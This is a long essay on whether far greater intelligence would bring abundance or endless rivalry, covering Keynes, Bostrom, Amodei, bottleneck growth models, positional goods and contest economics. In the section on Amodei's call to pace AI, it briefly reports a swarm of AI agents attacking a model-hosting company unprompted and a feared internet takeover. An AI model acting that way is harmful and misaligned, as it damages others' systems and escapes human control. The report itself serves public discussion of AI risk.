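# Would far greater intelligence bring paradise, or only new contests between equals?

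## What exactly is in dispute?

People who write about the far future disagree over what life would be like if minds, human or artificial, became far more capable than any alive today. Some expect such minds to abolish toil, disease and shortage, and life to be good afterwards. Others expect these minds to obstruct one another once nature no longer limits them, and think life would then be either as troubled as it is now or rather boring. The question is older than computers and mainly philosophical, though economists and game theorists have much to say about parts of it.

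Most of the dispute appears in an exchange between two readers of *Complex Novelty* (2008), a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky asked whether very intelligent beings with unlimited time would run out of things worth doing. One reader argued that fun comes from overcoming adversity, so if nature no longer offers a serious challenge, the only fun left is conflict with other minds of similar power. That reader concluded that the future probably holds "continual violent strife". Another reader agreed that there would be strife but said it need not be violent, since two people can enjoy competing at chess without anyone dying.

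A game designer who joined the thread doubted the starting point, saying that most designers think fun comes from learning new skills. Games so often include adversity, the designer said, because it forces players to make complicated decisions, and before video games the easiest way to create such decisions was to add a second player.

### The two arguments

The hopeful case runs as follows.

1. A radical growth in intelligence removes the frictions of physical life.
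2. Those frictions cause most of what is bad in life.
3. What remains once they are gone can be made good.
4. Therefore a radical growth in intelligence opens the way to a good future.

Intelligence here means the ability to solve problems, and radical growth in intelligence means raising that ability far beyond today's best human minds, through enhanced people, artificial systems or both. The frictions of physical life are the natural obstacles to getting what one wants: toil, illness, ageing, shortage, distance and delay. The definition of intelligence leaves out what a mind wants, so a superb problem-solver may be kind, cruel or indifferent. The claim that the rest of life can be made good therefore needs its own argument.

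The doubtful case starts from the same event.

1. When the frictions are gone, other minds remain.
2. Those minds grow as capable as one's own.
3. So striving turns into peer contests, that is, rivalries between minds of about equal ability over resources, rank or a game.
4. Peer contests are either harmful or empty.
5. Therefore life would be as troubled as ours, or boring.

Those who expect paradise and those who expect new contests both assume that greater intelligence can overcome natural problems, and neither conclusion follows if it cannot. Someone who doubts paradise can accept that it would end cancer and hunger. The two sides disagree only about whether what remains after that can be made good.

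The doubtful case has a gap, because other minds could survive without all striving becoming rivalry. To close it, one has to add that people must go on striving and that they will find nothing to strive at except competing with each other. The reader who predicted violence closed it by tying fun to adversity, a link the game designer denied. Someone who learns the violin for the pleasure of playing it is striving without an opponent.

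A single kind of contest that is neither harmful nor empty would refute the claim that all contests between peers are one or the other. The chess reply seems meant to supply one. It shows that rivals can compete without hurting each other, but it leaves open whether a thousand years of chess would be worth having.

The philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer argued, without considering machines, that paradise would make people miserable. In an essay first published in 1851 and included in *The Essays of Arthur Schopenhauer*, he imagined a land of milk and honey where every wish comes true at once. People there would die of boredom, hang themselves, or turn to war and murder, until they had inflicted more suffering on themselves than nature inflicts on them now. His prediction rests on the theory that satisfaction is only the end of some want or pain, so a life without want would contain nothing to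 enjoy. That theory seems false, because a person can enjoy a good tune overheard in the street without having lacked it beforehand. Without the theory, the prediction of universal boredom needs evidence about human psychology. Schopenhauer's observation that people spend far too much effort on what others think of them has held up better, and having plenty to eat would not change that.

### Real stakes and game stakes

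"Harmful or empty" also confuses what the loser of a contest stands to lose with whether the participants find it worthwhile. A contest has real stakes if losing deprives someone of something they need or want outside it, such as income, land or life. It has game stakes if the loss stays inside the game. Participants may or may not find either kind worthwhile, so there are four possible outcomes, and people who argue about the future of competition often shift from one to another.

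One reader of *Complex Novelty* finds running and hitting a yellow ball dull on their own, but finds tennis satisfying and can play against an equal for as long as muscles hold out. A reader of *High Challenge*, another of Yudkowsky's posts, loves fighting but as a father will not accept the risk. He gets some of the same satisfaction from simulated combat online, which he calls "Competition with minimised risk" but also a poor substitute.

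Games can disappoint as well. Another commenter under *Complex Novelty* imagined a world in which machines do everything better than people, leaving only competition between humans. In that world, chess and sprinting each have one winner, and only a few others come close enough to keep training. Everyone else no longer has a reason to try, and in the story the commenter gives up and settles for endless artificial pleasure.

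The economist Jörg Bibow (2024), in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren—90 Years Later*, uses the American working week as an example of real stakes without much satisfaction. Americans work significantly more than Western Europeans at similar levels of productivity, and so earn more per head, yet the United States ranks far behind the Nordic countries on measures of happiness. Bibow thinks the desire for superiority and the fear of falling behind the neighbours may keep people working hard "perhaps forever". He also blames a thinner welfare state and the influence of finance, so rivalry can explain only part of the pattern.

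Contests with real stakes can also be satisfying. When two engineering firms bid for the same bridge, the loser forgoes real money, but the engineers on both sides may still count those months among the best of their careers. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge observed that losers in today's world tend to adopt the winners' tricks and end up working in the winners' enterprises, which makes losing much less deadly.

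The reader who predicted violent strife belongs with the bridge-builders, because that reader expected the strife to be fun. But a war that its soldiers enjoy is still a catastrophe for everyone else in its path. So the hopeful side has to consider how contests between future rivals would affect bystanders, as well as whether the rivals would enjoy them.

The line between the two sorts of stakes is not fixed either. Yudkowsky remarked in an early essay, *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), that prestige, or the respect of one's community, may well make a game a real-world one. This matters for a post-scarcity world, where ordinary material goods are so cheap that nobody goes without them. Even there, not everyone can have positional goods, such as first place in a tournament or the best view over a bay, because their value depends on having more than others or standing above them. If rank is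 most of what people still want, losing at chess may hurt a good deal, and the chess player's reply to the prophet of violence looks less secure than it did.

### Everyone, or only some

The doubtful case is the one in which everyone's intelligence rises together. Suppose everyone's ability doubles. Researchers find the cure for a disease sooner, and every patient gains. But a medical school with a hundred places still admits a hundred students, and the applicants rank in roughly the same order as before. If only one applicant's ability doubles, that applicant gets a place as well as the cure. Each person therefore has a reason to want enhancement even if enhancing everyone would leave the ranking unchanged, and a gain that looks large to one person may be much smaller when everybody has it.

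If only some minds become far more intelligent, they no longer compete with equals, and the worry is domination rather than endless rivalry. Vinge had this worry about people who link their brains to computers. He wrote that enhancing individuals creates a "rather sinister elite", because millions of years of evolution have led humans to see competition "in a deadly light". He thought a creature built from scratch might turn out more benign. That was a guess, and whether it is right depends on who builds the creature and what they build it to want.

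The extreme case is a superintelligence, a mind that greatly outperforms the best humans in practically every field of thought. Vinge distinguished a mind that runs faster than a human's from one that is better in kind, and asked whether a dog's mind, run at enormous speed for a thousand years, would ever have a human insight. If the difference in kind is real, two superintelligences need not be equals either.

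The relationship between the most powerful agents matters as much as their intelligence. A singleton is a single decision-making order at the highest level that can prevent rivals from arising. A world government or a single artificial system might be one. In a multipolar world, several powerful agents coexist and none can dictate to the rest. The prediction of continual violence makes sense only in a multipolar world or under a singleton that tolerates violence among its subjects. Under an effective and peaceable singleton, people could still compete for medals and admirers, but they would depend entirely on the goodwill of whoever or whatever was in charge.

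### From Keynes to Bostrom

The British economist John Maynard Keynes put figures on the hopeful case in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), which he completed during a worldwide slump. Assuming no important wars and no important increase in population, he predicted that the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be between four and eight times as high in a hundred years. He based this on compound growth. Capital that grows by 2 per cent a year multiplies more than sevenfold in a century, and he also put the yearly gain in technical efficiency at over 1 per cent. People might then work three hours a day, or fifteen a week, chiefly because they would be discontented with no work at all.

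Keynes predicted growth well. In *The 15-Hour Week*, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2021) puts British income per person in 2011 at a little over five times its 1931 level. Men's yearly working hours fell by more than a quarter over those eighty years but were still far above the 780 implied by Keynes's 15-hour week. His prediction about leisure looks better over a whole lifetime. Crafts calculates that a man of twenty in 2011 could expect about 268,000 waking hours of leisure and housework, 58 per cent more than the 169,000 for a man of the same age in 1931. About 70 per cent of the gain comes in retirement.

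Gethin and Saez (2026), in *How Much Does the World Work?*, are much harsher. Using surveys from 160 countries, they find no fall in working hours among people aged 20 to 59 as countries grow richer. The American average for that age group, including people without jobs, was about 30 hours a week in 1900 and is virtually the same today, because women's paid hours rose as men's fell. But WID.world's *Past and future trajectories for labour hours, productivity, gender inequality* (2025) reports a World Inequality Lab study that finds Keynes broadly right that hours fall as productivity rises, though unevenly across regions and social groups. Part of the dispute is over whom to count. Crafts follows men into old age, while Gethin and Saez study both sexes between 20 and 59.

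The missing fifteen-hour week gives the doubters only weak support, even though people who could afford to stop working have carried on. Gethin and Saez explain differences in hours mostly by schooling, pensions and labour law. Crafts adds that a long retirement is expensive and people have to save for it. He also lists several explanations from other economists, including keeping up with one's fellow citizens, advertising and the arrival of new things to buy.

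Keynes divided human needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which they feel only if satisfying them lifts them above their neighbours. Growth can meet the absolute needs, but he conceded that the desire for superiority "may indeed be insatiable", since it rises with the general level. He also dreaded the coming leisure. The idle rich already had it, and it seemed to him that most of them had failed disastrously at living with it. He trusted that people would do better with more experience.

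Keynes imagined people growing richer while their minds stayed the same, but Vinge imagined minds themselves changing. Writing in 1993, he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. It might come through computers, networks combined with their users, close links between people and machines, or biology. Even in the best version of that future, he saw a problem that Keynes did not have to face. An immortal mind whose capacity never grew would, after a few thousand years, resemble "a repeating tape loop". To go on living it would have to grow, and it might then feel little kinship with the person it once was.

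Yudkowsky's *Singularity Fun Theory* addressed the problem of boredom. He argued that human emotions are suited to a hostile universe, and that in a friendly one a person might never have the chance to save a loved one's life. His remedy was emotional involvement in an endless supply of new problems, together with multiplayer social games more complex than any we have. The doubters see contests between peers as the problem that remains when everything else is fixed, but Yudkowsky counted them among the things that would make such a life worth living. He later argued in *Complex Novelty* that fun space, his term for the set of problems neither trivial nor impossible for a given mind, expands as the mind does.

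*Superintelligence* (2014), by the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, dealt with what might happen if the development of AI goes wrong. His *Deep Utopia* (2024) supposes that it goes right, and that people make good use of the enormous powers it gives them. The result is what he calls a post-instrumental condition, in which human effort is not needed for any practical purpose. This goes well beyond post-scarcity, where goods are cheap but people may still have to tend the machines. People in a post-instrumental world might have to fall back on artificial purposes, which are goals they create or adopt to have something to strive for, as players do in a game. By supposing that everyone uses the new powers well, Bostrom sets aside the part of the doubtful case about violence and addresses the part about emptiness. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has since replied to him about competition.

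## How much of the hardship of physical life can intelligence remove?

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* begins after people have solved their practical problems. Several heads of AI companies expect to solve them, and some give dates. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, predicted in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He thinks a shortage of both has long held humanity back, and that with plenty of them and good governance, people could in theory have anything else. In his account, people would build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, and those robots would then dig the ore, drive the trucks and run the factories that make more robots.

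Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, similarly argued at Davos in January 2026 that AI, robotics and solar power could bring unprecedented global abundance (World Economic Forum, 2026). In the Forum's transcript, he calculates economic output by multiplying the number of robots by their average productivity. He predicts that in a "benign scenario" robots will outnumber people and make so much that nobody can think of anything more to ask for. Brezar (2026) reported in *Elon Musk predicts robot-majority future in first Davos appearance* that he also offered to solve human ageing.

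Musk's multiplication is correct, but he takes each robot's productivity as given. Without enough copper and electricity, a billion robots would be idle much of the time. People would also still want positional goods, however many robots there were.

Altman and Pachocki (2026) later made a humbler comparison in *Built for broad benefit*, likening AI to electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s. People there had hauled water and washed clothes by hand, and much of their day ended at sunset. Electric pumps and appliances removed some of the hardest work, although the benefits came slowly and unevenly. Altman and Pachocki also reject complete automation as unfulfilling and dangerous. A month later Altman told a podcast that OpenAI was close to "a genie that can grant any wish", according to NDTV Profit's *A Genie That Can Grant Any Wish*. The town is the better guide because it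 is a real case of technology removing toil from people whose minds stayed the same.

### What a country of geniuses would have to wait for

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Dario Amodei, is the most careful of the hopeful visions and one of the older ones. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, imagined an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for weeks and to direct laboratory equipment. It would run in millions of copies, each thinking ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and then asked what would still slow the geniuses down.

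Amodei borrowed his answer from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. Similarly, we can ask how much extra intelligence would help with a given task, and what else the task needs that might run short. Amodei listed five limits on what extra intelligence can achieve. The first is the speed of the outside world, since cells grow at their own rate and many experiments can start only when earlier ones have finished. The second is data. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of clever theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Third, some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a vastly better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead. Fourth, laws, habits and governments restrict what can be done, and an AI that shared human values would respect many of these restrictions even where they were inefficient.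 The fifth is physical law.

Amodei expected intelligence to get round many of these obstacles eventually. Clever researchers might learn from cells in a dish what now requires experiments on live animals, or design a bigger accelerator. He guessed that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. By then medicine might prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer by 95 per cent or more, and be on the way to doubling the human lifespan to 150. But he was very sceptical that a hundred years of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments have to follow others.

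He gave three reasons for thinking that biology is short of talent. A few researchers make many of the great discoveries, often several each. Several discoveries came years after they became possible. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. And successful projects often began as cheap afterthoughts. These observations suggest that skill matters, but they could have other explanations. A scientist who makes one great discovery gets a better laboratory for the next, and an overlooked idea looks obvious mainly to people who know that it worked.

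His case for a longer life is weaker. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, and he describes another doubling as "on trend". Yet he grants that the rise came mostly from saving children, so it is little evidence that anyone can slow ageing in adults. He also mentions drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent. These are more relevant, but rats live only a few years, so researchers can test such drugs much faster in rats than in people.

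Amodei was less confident about poverty, because economies depend so much on human institutions. In his "dream scenario", poor countries grow by 20 per cent a year, which would multiply their income about sixfold in ten years. He was even less confident about peace. He saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour peace and democracy as he expected it to favour health, since it can help both sides in a conflict. So Amodei, who wrote the best-known hopeful vision, accepts a good part of what the doubters say. Intelligence may overcome natural hardships while people remain, in his words, "a threat to each other".

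### Amodei's change of mind about speed

In 2024 Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to develop powerful AI quickly and stay ahead of autocracies. In January 2026 he published a long warning that AI might seize power, help autocrats or let individuals make bioweapons, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast coming changes*. He still wanted democracies to move fast then, but by September he had changed his mind and wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

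Amodei gave two reasons for pacing AI development. The first was that AI had begun to help build its successors, and progress had become drastically faster since roughly the summer. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, unprompted. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination among companies in democracies, then agreements between governments. The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* that Altman publicly agreed on the need for pacing. Alberto adds in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

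Amodei stands by his promises, and writes in the same essay that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, but asks for laws that include limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

The limits he listed in 2024 help explain why he could keep his hopes and still want to slow down. Developing a cancer drug involves experiments on cells, trials in patients and approval by regulators, all of which take time. Someone releasing a computer virus faces none of these delays and is already willing to break the law. Bottlenecks may therefore delay many of the benefits of AI for years while doing much less to delay some of the harms.

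### How one slow task holds back the rest

A simple model shows how much a bottleneck can matter. Suppose an economy consists of ten equally important tasks and at first does one unit of each. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily people can replace one task with another. If it is one half, when one task becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to another, people cut their relative use of it by only half a per cent. The tasks are complements, like growing food and transporting it, where extra grain is of little use to a city that has no trucks to bring it in.

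With an elasticity of σ, the standard formula for output Y from the amounts of the ten tasks, y₁ to y₁₀, is

Y = [(y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + … + y₁₀^((σ−1)/σ)) / 10]^(σ/(σ−1)).

When σ is one half, both exponents equal −1, and the formula becomes

Y = 10 / (1/y₁ + 1/y₂ + … + 1/y₁₀).

At the start every fraction equals 1, so they add up to 10 and output is 1.

Now suppose AI can do unlimited amounts of nine of the ten tasks for free. Their nine fractions shrink towards zero. If the tenth task keeps the same workers and machines, its fraction is still 1. Output then approaches 10 divided by 1, so it can rise at most tenfold, however capable the AI becomes.

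Most of that gain comes early. If AI makes the nine tasks ten times as productive, the fractions add up to 1.9 and output rises to about 5.3. Another tenfold improvement raises output only to about 9.2. A country of geniuses might therefore transform such an economy, but making them much smarter would hardly improve it further.

But suppose the people and machines that used to do the nine tasks all move to the tenth and do it as well as those already there. That task now has ten times the inputs, so it produces 10 units and its fraction falls to one tenth. Output is 10 divided by one tenth, which is 100. Output in this economy can therefore rise at most a hundredfold, and it would rise less if those who moved were worse at the tenth task, as accountants might be at nursing.

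Both figures depend heavily on the elasticity. In every row of this table, nine of the ten tasks become free.

| Elasticity of substitution | Largest output if inputs stay put | Largest output if freed inputs move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (tasks needed in fixed proportions) | no gain | 10-fold |
| 1/4 | about 2.2-fold | about 22-fold |
| 1/2 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 3/4 | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

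Nobody knows which row applies to the far future, and the elasticity itself can change because inventions create substitutes. A telephone call can replace a journey, and a vaccine can replace a stay in hospital. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects to Amodei's limits for much the same reason. The reader grants that some may be hard limits, but doesn't see how anyone could be confident that most of them can't be sped up or circumvented.

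The bottleneck argument is often a good objection to the idea that superintelligence will transform everything in a few days, but it is a much weaker objection to the hope of abundance. A hundredfold rise in output would be far larger than the gain Keynes predicted. People who hope for abundance should worry more about which task remains the bottleneck. If it is nursing, old people might own many cheap things and still lie in bed waiting for somebody to help them up.

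### When the ceiling disappears

In the model, AI never learns to do the tenth task. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what happens if it does. Restrepo, an economist at Yale who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes that for every kind of valuable work, some finite amount of computing can do the same job, with computers controlling machines where the job is physical. He also assumes that total computing power keeps growing without bound.

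He then divides work into two kinds. Work is a *bottleneck* if output can keep growing forever only when the amount of that work also grows forever or the value of an extra unit of it rises without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, delivering goods, advancing science and keeping order. Work is *supplementary* if output can keep growing forever while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays bounded. He suggests the arts, hospitality, judicial work and perhaps academic economics as examples.

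Restrepo proves that computers will eventually do all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. If some of it were left to people alone, the economy would have more and more of everything else, because computing power grows and the human workforce does not. An extra hour of that human work would become ever more valuable, until it was profitable to use computers for it, even if they needed an enormous amount of computing power to match a person.

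After that, people and computers no longer hold each other back. If all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

Y = A × (Q + H),

where Q is the stock of computing power, H is human labour measured by the computing power it saves, and A is the output from one unit of computing. Before, a shortage of people could limit what computers achieved. Now the two simply add up, and in the long run output grows as fast as computing power does.

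Growth is faster still if computers also do science. Output then grows at the growth rate of computing power multiplied by (1 + 1/β), where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If computing power grows by 10 per cent a year and β is 2, output grows by 15 per cent a year. Income would double about every five years, but the growth rate would stay constant instead of rising.

So the tenfold and hundredfold ceilings apply only while machines cannot do some essential task, and a single bottleneck need not hold growth down forever. But this result is only about growth, and work that is supplementary in Restrepo's sense may still matter a great deal to the people who need it. A country with too few judges could grow richer every year while defendants waited years for their trials.

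Computing power may also have to grow a great deal before it stops being scarce. Restrepo puts the peak capacity of all the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations a second, and that of one human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. By those estimates, all the computers together match 1,000 to 100,000 brains. The comparison is rough, since a pocket calculator does long division better than a brain despite having a tiny fraction of its capacity.

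Some people may suffer during the transition. If computing power is scarce, Restrepo expects machines to take over work gradually and total wages to rise. If automation is instead held back by the lack of better software, each breakthrough can eliminate a job at once, and wages in that trade may fall sharply. Workers as a group end up earning more than before, provided that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. Their share of all income still falls towards zero, with nearly all of it going to the owners of computers. How far the poorest escape hardship would then depend largely on whether they owned some of the machines or received part of the proceeds, and Restrepo discusses both possibilities.

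### What faster thinking has achieved so far

AI should raise output most easily in software, where work doesn't have to wait for physical processes such as cell division. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent, but software releases rose by only 30 per cent, with no matching increase in downloads.

The model with an elasticity of one half shows how this could happen. Suppose that writing code makes up 36 per cent of the work behind a release, and the rest is deciding what to build, testing it and fixing what breaks. If programmers write code 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, releases rise by 30 per cent. The 36 per cent was chosen to fit, so the example illustrates the bottleneck explanation but does not prove it. Programmers may instead have written more code that was not worth releasing. Downloads are also limited, because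 people do not get more time to use programs when more are written.

AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, is a clearer success in biology. It predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. Working out one shape in the laboratory can take months or years, while AlphaFold often needs minutes or hours. It won its creators a Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and Amodei points out that it did far better than decades of careful physics modelling. AlphaFold replaced a good deal of slow physical work, but a researcher who knows a protein's shape still has to find a drug that acts on it and then test the drug on people.

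Amodei thinks that better drugs would also shorten clinical trials. Trials are often huge because the drugs have small effects. The average cancer drug adds only a few months of life, and doctors need many patients to tell such a small benefit from chance. A drug with twice the effect generally needs only about a quarter as many patients. The mRNA vaccines against COVID support his view, since they worked very well and won approval in nine months. But they were also approved quickly partly because governments were desperate for a vaccine and the disease was so common that cases accumulated quickly in the trials.

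Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, take a more sceptical view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a technology, building useful products with it, and getting people to adopt those products and organise their work around them. The later stages happen only as fast as human institutions change. When electric motors arrived, many factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned whole factories around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

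The best reply is that Amodei's imagined AI, unlike an electric motor, could redesign the factory. It does the tasks of a capable employee, so it could plan the new layout, write the manuals and train the staff. He also thinks that people usually adopt technologies they can choose for themselves, such as medicines and mobile phones, which spread quickly through sub-Saharan Africa without charity. The technologies that stall tend to be those that a whole society has to decide on together, like nuclear power. Even so, he expected only about half of AI's health benefits to reach the poorest countries within five to ten years.

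This reply seems strong for a new firm that can build everything around AI from its first day, but weaker for a hospital or a court, where the delay often comes from people who have a right to be consulted. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei himself compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a walking tree who needs a day to say hello to another tree. An AI could draft a law in a minute, but a parliament would still want to debate it, and most citizens would want that too.

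### Limits that no intelligence can lift

Some of the hardships of physical life come directly from the laws of physics, which, so far as anyone knows, cannot change the way human institutions can.

Energy is one limit. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and the sunlight that reaches the Earth carries roughly 170,000 trillion. If energy use grew by 2 per cent a year, it would equal all of that sunlight in about 460 years and the entire output of the sun in a little over 1,500. Better machines can do more with each unit of energy, but computers cannot become more efficient for ever, because erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. Restrepo's assumption that computing power grows without bound therefore cannot be strictly true. He cites an estimate that it might one day reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, which leaves room for about 110 more doublings. Such a limit hardly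 matters for ordinary comforts unless the number of minds keeps growing as well.

Greater intelligence can, however, make distance more of a nuisance. Nothing travels faster than light, and a radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars. To a mind that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person, a 20-minute delay would seem to last 33 hours. Even a message from London to Sydney would seem to take nearly six seconds. Fast minds might cope by living close together, or by slowing themselves down while they waited for messages.

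Chaos also limits what a better mind can foresee. Suppose small errors in a forecast double every day. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately would then extend useful prediction by only ten days, and adding another ten days would require measurements a thousand times more accurate again.

Some experiments take as long as the process they study. To find out whether a drug taken at forty prevents dementia at eighty, researchers can wait forty years or look for an early sign in the blood that predicts the disease. Amodei thinks reliable signs of this kind may be what research on ageing needs most. Researchers could use blood samples stored decades ago to learn which signs are linked to dementia, but to learn whether a new drug that removes the sign also prevents the disease, people would still have to take it and grow old.

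## What do people still compete for when goods are plentiful?

Even if machines one day supply everyone with food, medicine and a comfortable house, they cannot put every house at the end of the same headland. The economist Fred Hirsch based a theory of rich societies on this kind of scarcity in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). In the chapter *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, he argued that no amount of growth can satisfy people's desires for distinction, exclusive access and positions of command, and that as these desires come to matter more, further growth does less to give people what they want. Hirsch's line "If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better" reappears in Xiao (2024), a study of how best to allocate positional goods.

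Hirsch divided the economy into a material part and a positional part. In the material economy, output can keep rising because better methods let each worker produce more. The positional economy contains whatever is scarce in some absolute or social sense, and whatever crowding spoils. Hirsch never defined a positional good precisely, but Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, concludes that he meant a scarce good whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, at least temporarily, unless its quality is allowed to fall. This is wider than the usual sense, which covers only goods valued for outranking others. A Rembrandt is positional in Hirsch's sense even if its owner shows it to nobody. So is a quiet beach, even if people love it for its own sake, because it stops being quiet when they all come.

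Hirsch described three things that can happen when too many people want such a good. They may crowd it, as when families move to the edge of a town to be near the fields and developers then build another suburb beyond their homes. They may bid for it, so that it goes to the richest. Or they may have to do more to qualify for it. Suppose a thousand people apply for a hundred senior jobs, and each spends an extra year at university to get ahead of the others. The same hundred people get the jobs, but the applicants have spent a thousand extra years at university in total.

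Students may also learn something during their education, as Hirsch's son Donald notes in the reflections included in the University of Ferrara's *Note Biografiche*. If a broadly educated workforce produces more, education is partly a race and partly a benefit to everyone. Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, accepts that some goods have an inherently limited supply but thinks Hirsch draws needlessly gloomy conclusions from this. The supply of many of the goods Hirsch uses as examples is less fixed than it looks. People can found new companies, which need new directors, and robots could restore a great deal of countryside.

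### What stays scarce

Rank is the clearest example of something no technology can increase. In a story by the fantasy writer Jack Vance, villagers sit on top of columns, supposedly to soak up healthy sunlight, and a rogue called Cugel plans to shorten every column by one segment. Crooked Timber's *The Sociology of Jack Vance II* (2013) defends his reasoning on the grounds that the villagers care only about sitting higher than their neighbours, and his plan leaves their order unchanged. Making every column a mile taller would also leave the order unchanged.

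Unique objects and places are scarce because of their history. A machine might copy a Rembrandt atom by atom. The copy would satisfy someone who wants to look at the picture, but not someone who wants the canvas that Rembrandt touched. Similarly, engineers could build a thousand new bays, but none would be the bay where someone's grandparents met.

The length of the day limits how much attention people can give. If a million admirers each wanted an hour alone with the same singer, she would need about 171 years to see them all, even at sixteen hours a day. Unlike first place, though, attention can be mutual. Two friends who talk each give and receive it, so everyone can have a friend even though not everyone can have an hour with the singer. Consent is harder to get around. A very clever mind might be able to manipulate someone into saying they loved it, but it would not then have the freely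 given love it wanted.

Political control stays scarce because some decisions bind everyone. People who disagree about church bells can live in different towns, but they cannot all have their way on whether to dam a river that runs through all of those towns.

Finally, those with very large aims may want unlimited raw resources. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell gives the example of utilitarians who value every additional happy mind as much as the last. If they could turn matter and energy into happy artificial minds, they would always want more of both. Trammell also mentions people who want ever more years of life. Most people would hardly notice losing half a galaxy's resources, so how fierce this competition becomes depends on the aims of a few people or machines.

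### What equal rivals spend

The economist Gordon Tullock gave the standard model of a contest. Two rivals want a prize worth 100 to each of them. Each decides how much to spend without knowing the other's choice, and neither gets the money back. A rival's chance of winning equals their share of all the spending. If one spends x and the other y, the first can expect to gain

100 × x / (x + y) − x.

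Suppose they each spend 1 at first, so that each has an even chance of winning and an expected gain of 49. If one spends 9 instead, that one's chance of winning rises to 90 per cent and the expected gain to 81. The other then does best by spending 21, and the best response to 21 is nearly 25. When both spend 25, neither can gain by changing the amount. Their chances are still even, but together they now use up half the value of the prize.

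When n equal rivals compete for a prize worth 100, each spends 100 × (n − 1) / n². Ten rivals therefore spend 9 each, or 90 in all, and each expects a net gain of only 1.

If every rival becomes ten times as effective, so that a unit of spending does ten times as much, the tens cancel in the formula for the chance of winning and the rivals spend as much as before. If instead two rivals have different abilities, a and b, each spends 100 × ab / (a + b)². When their abilities are 9 and 1, each spends 9, and the abler one wins nine times in ten. The weaker rival spends little because it is unlikely to win, so the stronger one doesn't need to spend much either.

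| Contest for a prize of 100 | Each spends | Total spent | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal rivals | 25 | 50 | 25 each |
| Two equal rivals, both ten times as effective | 25 | 50 | 25 each |
| Ten equal rivals | 9 | 90 | 1 each |
| Two rivals with abilities of 9 to 1 | 9 | 18 | 81 and 1 |

Contests between two rivals waste the most when the rivals are equals. This is probably the best support economics offers for doubting that far greater intelligence would bring paradise, since skeptics assume that other minds will grow as capable as one's own.

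Greater wealth does not necessarily reduce what rivals lose by competing. If goods become a tenth as valuable to people while first place matters as much as ever, rivals put ten times as many goods into the contest and lose as much as before. They lose less only if they have nothing left to put in that they would miss. Two people with thousands of idle robots, for example, could use all of them in a contest and hardly feel the loss. But if hours of practice decide the winner, they have to take those hours from other things they want to do.

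### When the waste disappears

The model assumes that effort achieves nothing except a better chance of winning. Making the effort partly enjoyable need not reduce the waste, because the rivals may try harder. Suppose each unit of effort gives back half a unit of pleasure. Two equal rivals then put in 50 units each instead of 25, and each gets 25 back in pleasure, so each still loses 25.

The result is quite different if people would do much of the work anyway. Suppose the first 30 units are enjoyable enough to be worth the effort, and only further effort is a burden. Both rivals then stop at 30, because one more unit would add about 0.8 to their expected winnings but impose a burden of 1, so no effort is wasted. This may be why a weekly tennis match between friends seems a good use of an evening, while training for the Olympics can take up a whole childhood.

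Effort can also benefit other people. If two laboratories spend 25 each racing to find a vaccine, and their discoveries are worth more than 50 to patients, the race is worth having even if both directors care only about the prize. But effort can also harm others. Drawing on the economist Roger Congleton's work on the side effects of status games, Henderson argues in *Some status games are worth playing* that it is better for strivers to want a fancy car than to want to be "the voluntary thought police". In a model by Amegashie (2024), people can gain status either by productive work or by fighting over existing wealth. The effect of caring more about status depends partly on how many rivals there are and how secure property is.

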